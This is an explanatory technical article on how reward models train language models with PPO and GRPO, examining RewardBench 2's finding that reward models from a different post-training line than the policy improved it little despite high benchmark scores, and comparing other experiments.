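# Reward models and policies built on different base models: effects on PPO and GRPO training

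## How does a reward model train a language model, and what can the two have in common?

A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number for how good the response is. It is usually a language model with a changed output layer. Developers of chat assistants use reward models in post-training, the stage after pretraining in which a model that only continues text learns to follow instructions and answer in ways people prefer. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (RL) for the rule that picks the next action. Here the actions are tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

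Developers usually compare reward models on benchmarks, because training a policy against each candidate is expensive. But a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train a policy well. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, reported that some of their highest-scoring reward models improved a policy very little, and that these had started from a different model than the policy. "A different model" can mean several things here.

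### From language model to reward model

The last layer of a language model turns an internal vector into a probability for every possible next token. To build a reward model, a developer takes an existing language model and replaces this layer with one that has a single output. In the usual construction, which Lambert shows in code in *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training, the network processes the prompt and response together, and the new layer converts the vector at the final token into the score. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), the technical report on a family of openly documented models, describes a reward model built this way, with the new layer initialised to small random numbers. All but a few thousand of the reward model's billions of weights come from the starting checkpoint, the exact model from which the developer initialises it.

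The developer then fits the reward model to preference pairs, each made up of a prompt *x*, a chosen response *y_c* and a rejected response *y_r*. Human annotators can choose between responses, but Lambert and colleagues used GPT-4o. For each prompt, they collected four responses from a pool of models, had GPT-4o rate each from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, and averaged each response's ratings. The response with the highest average became *y_c*, and they drew *y_r* at random from those with a lower average. Their data mix for the 8-billion-parameter model contained 271,409 pairs.

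The fitting rests on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It ties the probability of a preference to the two scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all pairs:

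$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

When both responses get the same score, the formula gives a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves all the preferences unchanged. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself. Each pair compares two responses to the same prompt, so the loss does nothing to make scores comparable across prompts.

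### Selecting with a reward model, and training against it

Best-of-n sampling is the simpler use of a reward model. The policy writes *n* responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change, so the reward model can only pick among responses the policy already produces. The sizes of the scores don't matter as long as the right response scores highest.

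RL changes the weights. The developer trains the policy to maximise expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from where it began:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

In this objective, π_θ is the policy, *D* is the set of training prompts, and π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before RL. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Lambert and colleagues tried values of 0.0325 and 0.05. At 0.05, a response that is a thousand times more probable under the policy than under the reference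 model loses about 0.35 points of reward. Whether that is a large penalty depends on how widely the reward model's scores vary.

The penalty is needed because a reward model is only an approximation, and a policy can learn to produce bad text that scores well. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), notes that the divergence grows without limit when the policy puts probability on text that the reference model gives practically none. Degenerate output therefore incurs a large penalty even when the reward model would score it highly.

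Most of this training uses one of two algorithms. The first, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses an extra network, the critic, which estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. In each PPO step, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each finished response, and the training program subtracts the KL penalty at each token. The program then compares the results with the critic's estimates and makes a response's tokens more probable if it did better than the critic predicted, or less probable if it did worse. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value, which limits how far a single batch can move the policy. The program also updates the critic to bring its estimates closer to the rewards received.

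The reward model scores a complete response and normally stays fixed during the run, while the critic predicts reward partway through a response and is updated as training proceeds. The choice of starting checkpoint for the critic can also link it to the policy or the reward model. PPO keeps four networks in memory (the policy, the reward model, the critic and the reference model), which Wang and colleagues count among its main drawbacks.

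Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a critic. In each step, the policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt and the reward model scores them all. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.87, so the adjusted values are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Every token in a response gets that response's value, and the update raises or lowers the tokens' probabilities accordingly, with the same kind of clipping as in PPO. If all four responses score the same, the adjusted values are zero and the policy learns nothing from the reward on that group.

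GRPO also keeps the KL penalty as a separate term instead of deducting it from the reward, and some recent versions drop the penalty. Wang and colleagues list the 2025 models OLMo 3 and Magistral as examples. Much GRPO training uses automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, and has no reward model. But the algorithm works with any source of scores. The last RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, added reward models for helpfulness and safety.

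### What benchmark accuracy measures

A reward-model benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of prompts and responses of known quality, without using it to train a language model. It counts how often the reward model gives the correct response the highest score. In RewardBench 2, most items have one correct response and three incorrect ones, so random scoring gets 25%, compared with 50% on benchmarks that use pairs. Its 1,865 prompts cover factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and "ties", which are questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

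Malik and colleagues collected the test's responses from 20 models and, in some cases, from people. The models include versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used a variety of models so that the test would not favour reward models built on any one of them. A reward model's score therefore measures how well it ranks text written mostly by models other than the policy a developer intends to train. During RL, the reward model scores a narrower range of text, because one policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and that policy's writing changes as the updates accumulate.

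Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Outside the ties domain, a reward model that scores the correct response 0.01 points above the others gets the same credit as one that scores it 5 points above. Under PPO, those two reward models could change a policy by very different amounts. Lambert and colleagues had already cautioned in 2024, citing earlier experiments, that strong benchmark results do not necessarily carry over to PPO.

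### What a reward model and a policy can share

Since a reward model starts life as a language model, it has a pedigree, and so does the policy. The models that matter most here form two trees:

```
Llama 3.1 8B Base
├── Llama 3.1 8B Instruct
└── Tulu 3 8B SFT → Tulu 3 8B DPO → Tulu 3 8B RL

Qwen 2.5 7B Base
└── Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct
```

Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 8B Base, then post-trained it to make the Instruct version. The Allen Institute for AI applied the Tulu 3 recipe to the same base, starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses. It then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, followed by RL on tasks with checkable answers. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B doesn't share a base model with the others.

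A reward model and a policy can have the same **pretrained base**, the model before any instruction tuning. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and all three Tulu 3 checkpoints have the same base. They also belong to the same model family, a looser term for all models descended from one developer's pretraining line.

A reward model and a policy can share a **post-training line**, the successive checkpoints of one recipe. Tulu 3 SFT, DPO and RL are on one line, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is on another. Two lines from the same base model can perform very differently. In the evaluations by Lambert and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 42.5 on the MATH benchmark and 75.2 on safety, while Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 31.5 and 93.1. A reward model is matched if it starts from a checkpoint on the policy's own post-training line, even a later one, and mismatched otherwise. Malik and colleagues call matched reward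 models "on-policy", which can be confusing because in RL the term usually describes text sampled from the policy itself.

A reward model and a policy can share a **tokenizer**, the program that splits text into tokens. The Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3 models split text the same way, but Qwen 2.5 has a different tokenizer. When the tokenizers differ, the training program has to turn the policy's tokens back into text and split that text with the reward model's tokenizer before the reward model can score it. Malik and colleagues left such reward models out of their PPO runs because of this complication. Models that share a tokenizer can still use different chat templates, the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's.

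Finally, the reward model's **preference data** can match the prompts on which the policy trains, regardless of which model the reward model was built from. For example, a developer can start a reward model from Tulu 3 8B SFT and train it only on the Skywork preference mix, about 80,000 pairs curated from existing datasets. If the policy then trains on prompts from the Tulu 3 mix, the reward model matches the policy's post-training line but not its data. The preference data can also include responses from models related to the policy. In 19,444 pairs of the Tulu 3 mix, one of the two responses came from a Tulu SFT model, so even a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learns from some Tulu responses if it trains on that mix.

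For a policy that starts from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the choice of starting checkpoint settles three of these matches:

| Reward model starts from | Same pretrained base | Same post-training line | Same tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, DPO or RL | yes | yes | yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | yes | no | yes |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | no | no | no |

The two lower rows both describe mismatched reward models, but they would support different conclusions. If a Qwen-based reward model trained the Tulu policy poorly, the cause could be the base, the post-training or the tokenizer, and the result alone would not show which. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has the same base and tokenizer as the policy. If the preference data were also the same, a poor result would point towards post-training. It would provide very little evidence about mixing model families, since Llama 3.1 8B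 Instruct and Tulu 3 belong to the same family.

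## What did RewardBench 2 find, and what did its experiment vary?

Malik and colleagues trained one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 different reward models. Three of these started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares the policy's pretrained base and tokenizer but comes from another post-training line. These three had the highest benchmark scores of the 17, but on average they improved the policy only about a quarter as much as nine reward models from the Tulu line did.

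Malik and colleagues released the paper in June 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The conference website lists it as *RewardEval*, with the benchmark renamed to match.

### How the benchmark works

Most earlier reward-model benchmarks reuse prompts from the evaluations that developers later run on their finished models, so any correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and those evaluations may be partly due to the shared prompts. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts from unreleased human queries to chatbots and checked the whole set for overlap with twenty common evaluations.

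RewardBench 2 used a different method in each domain to decide which responses were correct. For factuality, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree, which removed about 30% of the candidate items. Small programs checked whether responses followed precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". All four responses to such a prompt came from the same model, so that they would differ in whether they followed the instruction rather than in general quality. In mathematics, the researchers used a majority vote among sampled answers to propose the correct one, then checked every item by hand. GPT-4o judged the safety responses against written rubrics. For the domain on staying on topic, a language model slightly rewrote the prompts so that the resulting responses missed the original request.

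The ties domain has its own scoring rule. A reward model earns credit for scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one, and also for leaving a wider gap between correct and incorrect answers than among the correct ones. For example, if the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, scores of 5 for "red", 4.5 for "green" and 1 for "brown" meet both conditions. Scores of 5, 2 and 1.5 meet only the first, because the gap between "red" and "green" is larger than the gap between "green" and "brown".

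The final score is a plain average over the six domains, so the 102 prompts on ties count as much as the 495 prompts on staying on topic. This weighting helped the Llama-based reward models. Among reward models trained on the Tulu and Skywork data together, the best one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8 and the best one built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 68.2. On ties they scored 76.4 and 60.6, a difference that accounts for more than half of the overall lead. Precise instruction following and mathematics account for most of the rest. The two models scored almost the same on safety.

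### The set-up of the PPO runs

Malik and colleagues trained about 120 reward models with 8 billion parameters, varying the starting checkpoint, the preference data, the learning rate (how large a step each update takes) and the number of epochs (passes through the data). For PPO, they picked 17 with a wide range of benchmark scores. Each PPO run took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours, while scoring an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the benchmark takes about eight minutes. Because PPO runs took so much compute, most configurations have only one reward model and one reported result.

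Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and used prompts from the Tulu 3 preference mix. Most of the reward models had been trained on that mix, so the prompts were not new to them, but the policy's responses were. PPO used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ with linear decay and a KL coefficient β of 0.05. For the reward models that had given poor PPO results, Malik and colleagues also ran PPO with a weaker KL penalty (β = 0.0325) and report that the gap remained.

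Malik and colleagues judged each trained policy by its average score on nine evaluations from the Tulu 3 suite. Lambert and colleagues describe the suite's development half as having twelve evaluations, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following, chat and safety. Malik and colleagues left out the coding test HumanEval because it largely duplicates HumanEval+, and the reading test DROP because they had trouble extracting answers. Those two exclusions would leave ten, so a third evaluation must also be missing from the average.

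The policy averaged 54.1 before PPO. For comparison, Tulu 3 8B DPO, which was trained on the same preference data without a reward model, averaged 60.3.

RewardBench 2 reports the PPO score of the best intermediate checkpoint across the settings tried. Picking the highest of several noisy measurements inflates every score a little. It also hides any decline late in training, since a policy that improved early and then got worse keeps its early score. A low result in the table therefore means the policy did not do well at any tested checkpoint.

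### The results, run by run

All the reward models in this table have 8 billion parameters. "Both" means the Skywork and Tulu preference mixes together.

| Run | Reward model starts from | Preference data | Learning rate, epochs | RewardBench 2 | After PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matched, with Tulu data** | | | | | | |
| 1 | Tulu 3 RL | Both | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 2 | 68.7 | 59.8 | 52.4 |
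| 2 | Tulu 3 SFT | Both | 3 × 10⁻⁶, 1 | 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| 3 | Tulu 3 RL | Both | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 1 | 64.8 | 59.9 | 51.7 |
| 4 | Tulu 3 SFT | Tulu | 3 × 10⁻⁶, 1 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 53.6 |
| 5 | Tulu 3 SFT | Tulu | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 2 | 60.0 | 60.1 | 52.2 |
| 6 | Tulu 3 SFT | Tulu | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 3 | 59.9 | 59.6 | 51.2 |
| 7 | Tulu 3 SFT | Tulu | 3 × 10⁻⁶, 1 | 59.1 | 60.3 | 53.0 |
| 8 | Tulu 3 SFT | Tulu | 2 × 10⁻⁵, 1 | 55.6 | 60.7 | 51.5 |
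| 9 | Tulu 3 SFT | Tulu | 2 × 10⁻⁵, 3 | 49.8 | 60.2 | 48.0 |
| **Matched, with flipped preferences** | | | | | | |
| 10 | Tulu 3 SFT | Tulu, flipped | 2 × 10⁻⁵, 1 | 42.0 | 56.4 | 49.8 |
| 11 | Tulu 3 SFT | Tulu, flipped | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 1 | 21.9 | 54.2 | 39.7 |
| 12 | Tulu 3 SFT | Tulu, flipped | 3 × 10⁻⁶, 1 | 6.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 |
| **Mismatched, same pretrained base** | | | | | | |
| 13 | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Both | 3 × 10⁻⁶, 1 | 72.9 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
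| 14 | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Both | 3 × 10⁻⁶, 1 | 71.9 | 55.8 | 55.7 |
| 15 | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tulu | 3 × 10⁻⁶, 1 | 69.4 | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| **Matched, without Tulu data** | | | | | | |
| 16 | Tulu 3 SFT | Skywork | 3 × 10⁻⁶, 2 | 66.7 | 57.0 | 50.0 |
| 17 | Tulu 3 SFT | Skywork | 3 × 10⁻⁶, 1 | 65.6 | 58.5 | 49.2 |

The nine matched reward models with Tulu data span almost 19 points on the benchmark, from 49.8 to 68.7. After PPO, their policies span only 1.2 points, from 59.5 to 60.7, all close to Tulu 3 8B DPO. The best policy overall came from a reward model with a benchmark score of 55.6, the second lowest in this group. Above some modest level of accuracy, matched reward models with higher benchmark scores did not produce measurably better policies on these evaluations.

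Accuracy did matter among the lowest-scoring reward models. For three controls, Malik and colleagues flipped preferences in the training data so that the reward model learned to score rejected responses above chosen ones. The worst control picked the right response only 6.1% of the time, against 25% for random scoring, and the best policy checkpoint trained with it scored 16 points below the starting policy. The control that scored 21.9, slightly under chance, left the policy's score unchanged, and the one that scored 42.0 raised it to 56.4.

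The three Llama-based reward models had the best benchmark scores, but none was more useful for training this policy than that last control, which Malik and colleagues had deliberately spoiled. Policies trained with the Llama-based models reached 54.5, 55.8 and 56.4, gains of 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 for the nine matched reward models.

### The closest comparisons

The groups in the table differ in several ways at once, but a few runs differ only in the reward model's starting checkpoint. Malik and colleagues trained the reward models in runs 4, 7 and 15 on the Tulu mix for one epoch at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. The reward model in run 15 was based on Llama, and the other two were built on Tulu 3 SFT. The Llama-based reward model scored 9.4 and 10.3 points higher on the benchmark than the other two, but the policy trained with it scored 3.1 and 3.9 points lower than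 theirs.

Runs 2, 13 and 14 each trained a reward model on both preference mixes, again for one epoch at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Run 2 started from Tulu 3 SFT, and runs 13 and 14 started from Llama models. The reward models from runs 13 and 14 scored 5.0 and 4.0 points higher on RewardBench 2 than the one from run 2, but the policies trained with them scored 5.9 and 4.6 points lower.

Two pairs of runs with identical listed settings give a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. After PPO, runs 4 and 7 differ by 0.8 points, and runs 13 and 14 differ by 1.3. Two pairs are too few to estimate the noise properly, but the gaps between the starting checkpoints are two to seven times as large as these differences.

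All three Llama-based reward models had trained on the Tulu mix, so unfamiliar prompts can't explain their results. The Skywork-only reward models test the opposite case, with a matching post-training line but mismatched prompts. Run 17 has the same learning rate and number of epochs as runs 2, 4 and 7, and its policy finished 1.9, 1.0 and 1.8 points behind theirs, respectively.

Changing the data lowered performance by 1 to 2 points, and changing the starting checkpoint lowered it by 3 to 6. Malik and colleagues also interpret the starting point as having the stronger effect. The smaller loss is harder to tell from noise, and it may come partly from the amount of data as well as the kind of prompt, since the Skywork mix is less than a third the size of the Tulu mix. No run combined a Llama-based reward model with Skywork data alone, so it isn't known whether the two losses would add together.

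Adding Skywork data to the Tulu mix did not visibly harm the matched reward models. The Llama-based ones trained with the added data had higher benchmark scores, and their policies were 0.6 to 1.9 points worse, but a difference of that size could be chance.

### The same reward models under best-of-16

The last column of the table shows the results when Malik and colleagues used the reward models only to select responses. For each prompt, they sampled 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the checkpoint PPO also started from, and took the highest-scoring one as the answer. They did this on seven tasks covering mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and chat. This set differs from the nine tasks used after PPO, so readers can compare the order of the reward models between the two columns, but not the levels of the scores.

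The order is very different here. The three Llama-based reward models come first, with 54.7, 55.7 and 56.4, and the best matched one reaches 53.8. Their benchmark lead therefore carried over to real tasks and did not come only from the ties domain. The text being scored was written by the same model that later improved little when trained with them, which suggests that they could pick out its better responses at least at the start of training.

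Malik and colleagues describe all five reward models with a mismatched starting checkpoint or mismatched data as strong on best-of-n and weak under PPO. That description fits the Llama-based models, but the two trained only on Skywork data did poorly on both. They scored 49.2 and 50.0 under best-of-16, lower than eight of the nine matched reward models with Tulu data. Mismatched checkpoints and mismatched data therefore seem to be different problems.

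Over a much larger set of 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 performance was 0.87. (A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together in a straight line, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means one falls in a straight line as the other rises.) The responses behind that result also came from a single model. Malik and colleagues tried three stronger generators as well, the finished Tulu 3 model and the Instruct versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but these answered correctly so often that the choice of reward model made too little difference to measure.

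### How much can 17 runs bear?

The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result depends almost entirely on which runs go into it:

| Runs included | Number | Correlation of benchmark score with PPO result |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | +0.72 |
| All except the reward model that scored 6.1 | 16 | +0.21 |
| All except the three with flipped preferences | 14 | −0.72 |
| Also without the three Llama-based ones | 11 | −0.43 |
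| Nine matched, with Tulu data | 9 | −0.26 |

Across all 17 runs, higher benchmark scores go with better policies, mostly because of the one reward model that almost always chose wrongly. Without the three controls, the correlation is just as strong but negative. In the remaining 14 runs, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 performance is about +0.66.

Most of the −0.72 correlation comes from the difference between groups of reward models, so it doesn't show that more accurate reward models generally train worse policies. Malik and colleagues chose these reward models to cover different conditions, and the highest benchmark scores in their selection all belong to reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Within the nine matched reward models, the correlation is −0.26, which can't be distinguished from zero with only nine values, and the policies differ by barely a point.

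The difference between the groups is better supported. All three Llama-based reward models produced worse policies than all nine matched ones with Tulu data. If the starting checkpoint made no difference, the chance of those three taking the bottom three places out of twelve would be 1 in 220. This is good evidence that reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did badly with Tulu 3 8B SFT in this set-up. But because all three came from one starting checkpoint and were tested on one policy, they are closer to a single case as evidence about mismatched reward models in general.

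### Other benchmarks would have misled in the same way

To check whether RewardBench 2 measures the wrong thing, Malik and colleagues scored the same 17 reward models on four other tests: the first RewardBench, RM-Bench, and the two parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect subtle errors and score responses without style bias. One part of PPE measures agreement with human preferences, and the other measures whether the reward model prefers correct answers. The correlations in this table again exclude the three controls with flipped preferences.

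| Benchmark | Nine matched, Tulu data | Three Llama-based | Two Skywork-only | Correlation with PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 49.8–68.7 | 69.4–72.9 | 65.6–66.7 | −0.72 |
| First RewardBench | 76.2–85.9 | 88.6–89.3 | 87.1–88.3 | −0.81 |
| RM-Bench | 65.9–69.1 | 70.1–71.2 | 66.1–67.3 | −0.72 |
| PPE, correctness | 57.5–61.6 | 63.7–64.6 | 59.3–59.5 | −0.72 |
| PPE, human preference | 59.5–63.5 | 63.2–63.5 | 61.0–61.1 | −0.29 |

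On the first RewardBench, the five reward models with a mismatch in starting checkpoint or data take the top five places, although they trained the policy worse than any of the nine. The three Llama-based reward models also score clearly higher than the others on RM-Bench and the correctness part of PPE. The groups overlap only on PPE's human-preference part, where the Llama-based reward models still score at the upper end of the range.

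These four rows make it unlikely that a peculiarity of RewardBench 2, such as the weight of its ties domain, produced the mismatch between benchmark and training. They aren't independent confirmations, though, because they all use the same reward models and PPO results. A developer who picked the top scorer of these 14 reward models on any of the first four benchmarks in the table would have picked a Llama-based one.

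### What differed between the reward models and the policy

Since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT share a pretrained base and a tokenizer, the PPO experiment contrasts two post-training lines.

Post-training can make a large difference to a reward model. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on both preference mixes, starting from Llama 3.1 8B Base and several of its descendants. The best reward model built on the base scored 64.9 on the benchmark. The best from each of the three Tulu checkpoints scored between 68.2 and 68.7, and the best from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8. Some specific strengths of the checkpoints also carried over to the reward models. Those built on the DPO and RL checkpoints of Tulu 3 did worse on safety than those built on the SFT checkpoint but better in most other domains, which matches how the checkpoints themselves differ. Malik and colleagues also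 found that reward models slightly preferred text from the model they were built on.

The paper's terms make its result easy to misread. Malik and colleagues use "base model" for any checkpoint a reward model starts from, including one that has been through full post-training. They also use "lineage" in two senses. When discussing benchmark scores, they write that starting checkpoints differ in what they offer "even within the same lineage and model family", where the lineage of Llama 3.1 8B Base includes both the Tulu checkpoints and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For PPO, they advise choosing a reward model of the same lineage as the policy. The reward models that failed were the three Llama-based ones, which share the policy's lineage in the broader sense, so the advice fits the results only if "lineage" means the Tulu line alone.

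All 17 reward models used in PPO were Llama-based, so "different lineage" here does not mean a different model family. Malik and colleagues also built reward models on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the best of which scored 73.3 on the benchmark, higher than any of the 17, but they left these out of PPO because of the different tokenizer. A Qwen-based reward model might train a Llama policy worse than the Llama-based ones did, since it is further from the policy in every respect, but the 17 runs don't show whether it would, or by how much.

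A reward model and a policy don't need to start from the same checkpoint. Runs 1 and 3 used reward models built on Tulu 3 RL, two training stages past the policy's starting point, and their policies scored 59.8 and 59.9. The nearest equivalent built on Tulu 3 SFT, run 2, scored 60.4 with a somewhat different learning rate. Within this one recipe, the distance from SFT through DPO to RL lowered the policy's score by no more than about half a point.

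The experiment did not test a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Base, which could have narrowed down the cause further. Such a model would share the policy's pretraining but have no instruction tuning. If it trained the policy as well as the matched reward models did, the poor results from the reward models built on Meta's post-trained Llama would probably be due to something that post-training added. If it did as badly as they did, the cause would more likely be the lack of Tulu's own fine-tuning. Malik and colleagues had trained reward models on Llama 3.1 8B Base for their benchmark comparison but did not use one in PPO.

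A larger limitation is that the experiment trained only one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The three mismatched reward models were also the only three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the results can't show whether the mismatch or the reward models themselves caused the poor results. Perhaps reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give poor training signals to any policy, which could happen because of how their scores are spread. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with both kinds of reward model would settle this. If the mismatch is the cause, the Llama-based reward models should now do well and the Tulu-based ones badly. If the Llama-based ones did badly again, the cause would be the reward models themselves.

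All 17 runs used PPO. Malik and colleagues mention GRPO as another algorithm that trains a policy on a reward model's scores, but did not run it. GRPO rescales the scores within each group of responses and has no critic, so a reward model that fails under PPO could behave differently under GRPO.

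## Has the effect appeared in other experiments, including GRPO and different model families?

Malik and colleagues observed the effect with one policy and one algorithm. Other experiments have trained policies with reward models from different model families. In the few cases where a matched and a mismatched reward model were trained on the same preference data, the policy improved about equally with both. None of these experiments reports figures for this comparison under GRPO.

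A proper test needs two reward models trained on the same preference data, one built on the policy's base model and one built on a different base model, with the rest of the training run held fixed. If the data differ, a better policy may reflect better preference labels. Adding a second policy that shares the other reward model's base model makes the test much stronger, because it separates any effect of matching from the general quality of the reward models.

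Four experiments are similar enough to compare. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu et al., 2025) trained four policies with PPO, using five existing reward models and two of its own. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) trained four smaller policies with 13 reward models, using RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which has no critic and compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) trained one policy through DPO on preference pairs selected with nine reward models. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song, Wu et al., 2026) trained a Qwen policy with several algorithms, including GRPO, and used a larger Qwen model as the judge.

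| Experiment | Policy | Reward models, by starting point | Optimiser | Matched control on the same data? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu 3 8B SFT; Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | PPO | Yes | Mismatched 3.1–5.9 points lower |
| Dou and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct; Gemma 2 27B | PPO | Yes, but the mismatched one is over three times larger | Mismatched 0.2 points higher |
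| Frick and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | The same two | DPO | Yes, with the same difference in size | No clear difference |
| Shang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Llama 3.2 1B; Qwen3 1.7B | RLOO | Same pretrained base; post-training line unclear | No difference |
| Shang and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B Base | Qwen3 1.7B; Llama 3.2 1B | RLOO | Same pretrained base | No clear difference |
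| Shang and colleagues | OLMo 2 1B SFT | 13 reward models, none built on OLMo | RLOO | No | Policy improved with all 13 |
| Dou and colleagues | InternLM3 8B Instruct | InternLM2; Llama 3.1; Gemma 2 | PPO | No | InternLM2-based ones did relatively well |
| Dou and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | InternLM2.5 (POLAR-7B) | PPO | No | Policy gained 9.0 points |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 397B, as a judge | PPO, GRPO and variants | No | One judge for all runs |

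Only the first five rows test the claim. The other four show at most that training across families can work.

### Reward models built on the policy's own checkpoint

The Skywork team trained two reward models on its preference mix, one starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the other from Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B. Dou and colleagues used each to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with PPO, so the Llama-based reward model and the policy started from the same checkpoint. The policy averaged 47.36 over 20 benchmarks before PPO, 49.22 after PPO with the Llama-based reward model, and 49.44 after PPO with the Gemma-based one.

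Too little training is an unlikely reason for the similar results. Each run took 32 GPUs about 48 hours, twice the GPU time of a run in RewardBench 2, and the policy's learning rate was about three times as high. But the Gemma-based reward model is much larger, so it could be better for any policy and still lose something through the mismatch. The other three policies allow a rough correction, since neither Skywork reward model is matched to them. This table gives the change in each policy's average score:

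| Policy | Before PPO | Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | InternLM2 7B | InternLM2 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 47.36 | +1.86 | +2.08 | +0.70 | +0.34 |
| InternLM3 8B Instruct | 56.49 | +1.43 | +1.85 | +1.33 | +1.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 54.95 | +2.09 | +2.89 | 0.00 | +1.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 64.49 | +1.59 | +2.15 | −0.20 | +0.76 |

The Llama-based reward model trails the Gemma-based one by 0.22 points on the Llama policy and by 0.42 to 0.80 points on the others. If matching base models explains the smaller gap, it narrowed the gap by between 0.2 and 0.6 points. Dou and colleagues averaged their results over several random seeds but do not report how much the results varied between seeds, so the smaller gap could be noise.

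The last two columns suggest a larger effect. Their reward models start from InternLM2, a model family from Shanghai AI Laboratory, and were trained on the same set of more than 2.4 million preference samples. Since none of the policies belongs to the Gemma family, the Gemma-based reward model can serve as a baseline for all four. The 7B InternLM2 reward model trails it by 0.52 points on the InternLM3 policy, but by 1.38 to 2.89 points on the Llama and Qwen policies. The 20B model trails it by 0.25 points on InternLM3 and by 1.39 to 1.74 points on the rest.

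Much of this difference comes from coding. Training with the 7B InternLM2 reward model raised InternLM3's coding score from 74.4 to 78.6, but lowered Llama's from 70.7 to 59.2 and the smaller Qwen policy's from 79.2 to 72.8. Preference data quality alone can't explain this, because each reward model's data are the same for every policy. Still, the evidence comes from a single InternLM policy, which may have been harder to damage for reasons unrelated to its family. InternLM3 is also a later generation than the InternLM2 models, so it shares a developer with the reward models but not a pretrained base.

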